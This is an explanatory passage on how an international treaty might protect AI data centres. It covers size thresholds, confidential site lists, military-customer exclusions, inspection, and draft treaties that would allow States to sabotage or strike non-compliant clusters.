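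The right size depends on the treaty's purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to restrict AI development, so their draft treaty sets a very low threshold, a cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The rack bound for Frankfurt would exceed it by itself. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to train a new model up to the size that the draft bans outright. But the draft's limit on further training of an existing model is ten times lower, and 16 H100s could reach it in about ten weeks. An owner could therefore break some of the rules without exceeding the threshold.

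Sixteen H100s draw perhaps 25 kilowatts with their servers and cooling, a fortieth of the lower British threshold for regulating data centres. A protection treaty could start far higher, because its purpose is to prevent serious losses. A high threshold would also ease the worry that a list of protected sites is a list of targets. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A list that started at 10,000 H100s, or about 15 megawatts, would reveal little that a capable rival couldn't find for itself.

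The parties should share the list of protected sites only between governments, as India and Pakistan do, because terrorists and activists don't have spy satellites to find the sites themselves. The treaty could borrow wording from the nuclear convention, which requires parties to protect information they receive in confidence and doesn't oblige them to share anything that would endanger a facility's security. The locations of the largest sites are often public anyway. The plan of a site's cooling system is more sensitive, but the treaty need not require parties to share it.

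### Military customers and inspection

The nuclear convention doesn't apply to material kept for military purposes or to any facility that contains it. A treaty that copied this exclusion would stop protecting an entire cloud data centre as soon as an army rented one server cabinet there. Operators would have to refuse military customers or give up protection.

A better draft would treat crime and war separately. A private arsonist deserves prosecution whether or not the building has a military customer, so the duties to prosecute or extradite could cover every data centre above the threshold. Only the promise not to attack would need to exclude military customers' data centres, and the exclusion could apply building by building. An army that wanted its supplier's other buildings to stay protected would then have a reason to put its own servers in a separate one.

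That promise would mean little if nobody could check which halls the army used. The nuclear convention leaves protection to each State and provides no inspectors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would register all large clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If the council running the agreement approved a challenge inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

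Counting chips would be easier than finding out what they are used for. According to the same draft, today's processors cannot reliably report how they are used, so inspectors would need continuing physical access, and secure versions might take two to five years to develop. Cloud companies would resist inspections because they promise their customers confidentiality. Under a protection treaty, inspectors might only need to establish that a hall had no military users, but even this could expose customer lists and network plans that would interest a saboteur.

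### All compute, or only compute open to inspection

Some supporters of a treaty want to keep data centres running no matter who owns them. Others fear what the largest data centres might produce, and would protect only those that let inspectors in.

The argument for protecting everything is that sabotage can kill people and cut off services whatever the servers are doing. States could also agree to blanket protection without first settling how dangerous AI is. If protection depended on inspection, a government might treat every data centre closed to inspectors as a legitimate target, and an arsonist might use the same excuse.

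Opponents of unconditional protection reply that it would shelter secret projects. If Ruritania were training a system that its neighbours had good reason to fear, the treaty would oblige them not to interfere with the data centre and to prosecute anyone who did. Tying protection to inspection would give Ruritania a reason to admit inspectors. This condition would also suit supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, who want sabotage to remain a credible threat against a State that races ahead.

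The two aims conflict less if the treaty divides its benefits. States could prosecute sabotage of any facility, but give the extra promise of non-attack and help with security only to facilities open to inspection. Pawlak and Géry address a similar worry about infrastructure their cyber treaty would leave out by noting that general international law still protects it. Likewise, the UN Charter would still forbid Ruritania's neighbours from bombing an uninspected data centre. The main disagreement is over whether a treaty should ever relax that ban.

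### Drafts that would allow States to disable data centres

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. Article XII of the later draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would explicitly allow States to take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, including governments that never joined. These actions range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on hardware.

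Under the article, a State could take Protective Action only if it had credible evidence and the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties would agree not to treat a Protective Action that met these conditions as aggression.

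The case for this starts from the belief that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so even one violation would be unacceptable. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would act against such a project whatever a treaty said, and that spelling out the threat makes it more credible and allows the treaty to limit it. Gathering chips into declared sites would also make them easier to disable. In an earlier paper from the same institute, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt and high in a world of unregulated sabotage threats. If they are right, sabotage under agreed rules should be compared with unregulated sabotage.

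The draft faces serious legal objections. A treaty can't take away the rights of a State that has not joined it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties. The draft relies on self-defence, which is no easier to invoke against a training run under this draft than under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, and uses that presumption in place of the evidence of hostile intent that even the more permissive lawyers demand. The draft has a stronger legal basis for action against its own parties, because a State may consent to foreign action on its soil. Lawyers disagree about whether the State could withdraw that consent once the aircraft were on their way.

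The draft's institutions would also favour the strongest countries. The council that reviews Protective Actions would at first consist of the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block a challenge inspection of its own sites or a finding that its strike was unjustified. A smaller country would have no such veto. It would also have trouble leaving, because a State that withdrew would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and could still face Protective Actions.

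Scher and colleagues expect that States could shut down data centres without much collateral damage. The 2026 strikes give some reason to doubt this, since they interrupted banking and glucose monitors as well as computing. Under the draft, declared data centres would keep running existing models for ordinary customers, so destroying one could cut off people who had nothing to do with the violation. The nuclear convention, by contrast, states that nothing in it authorises force against a peaceful facility.

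The draft mentions an option for discouraging withdrawal that is less violent than bombing buildings. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. Using a switch under conditions both countries had agreed to would not be unlawful sabotage. But a thief or rogue official who gained control of a switch could disable more hardware than an arsonist could.
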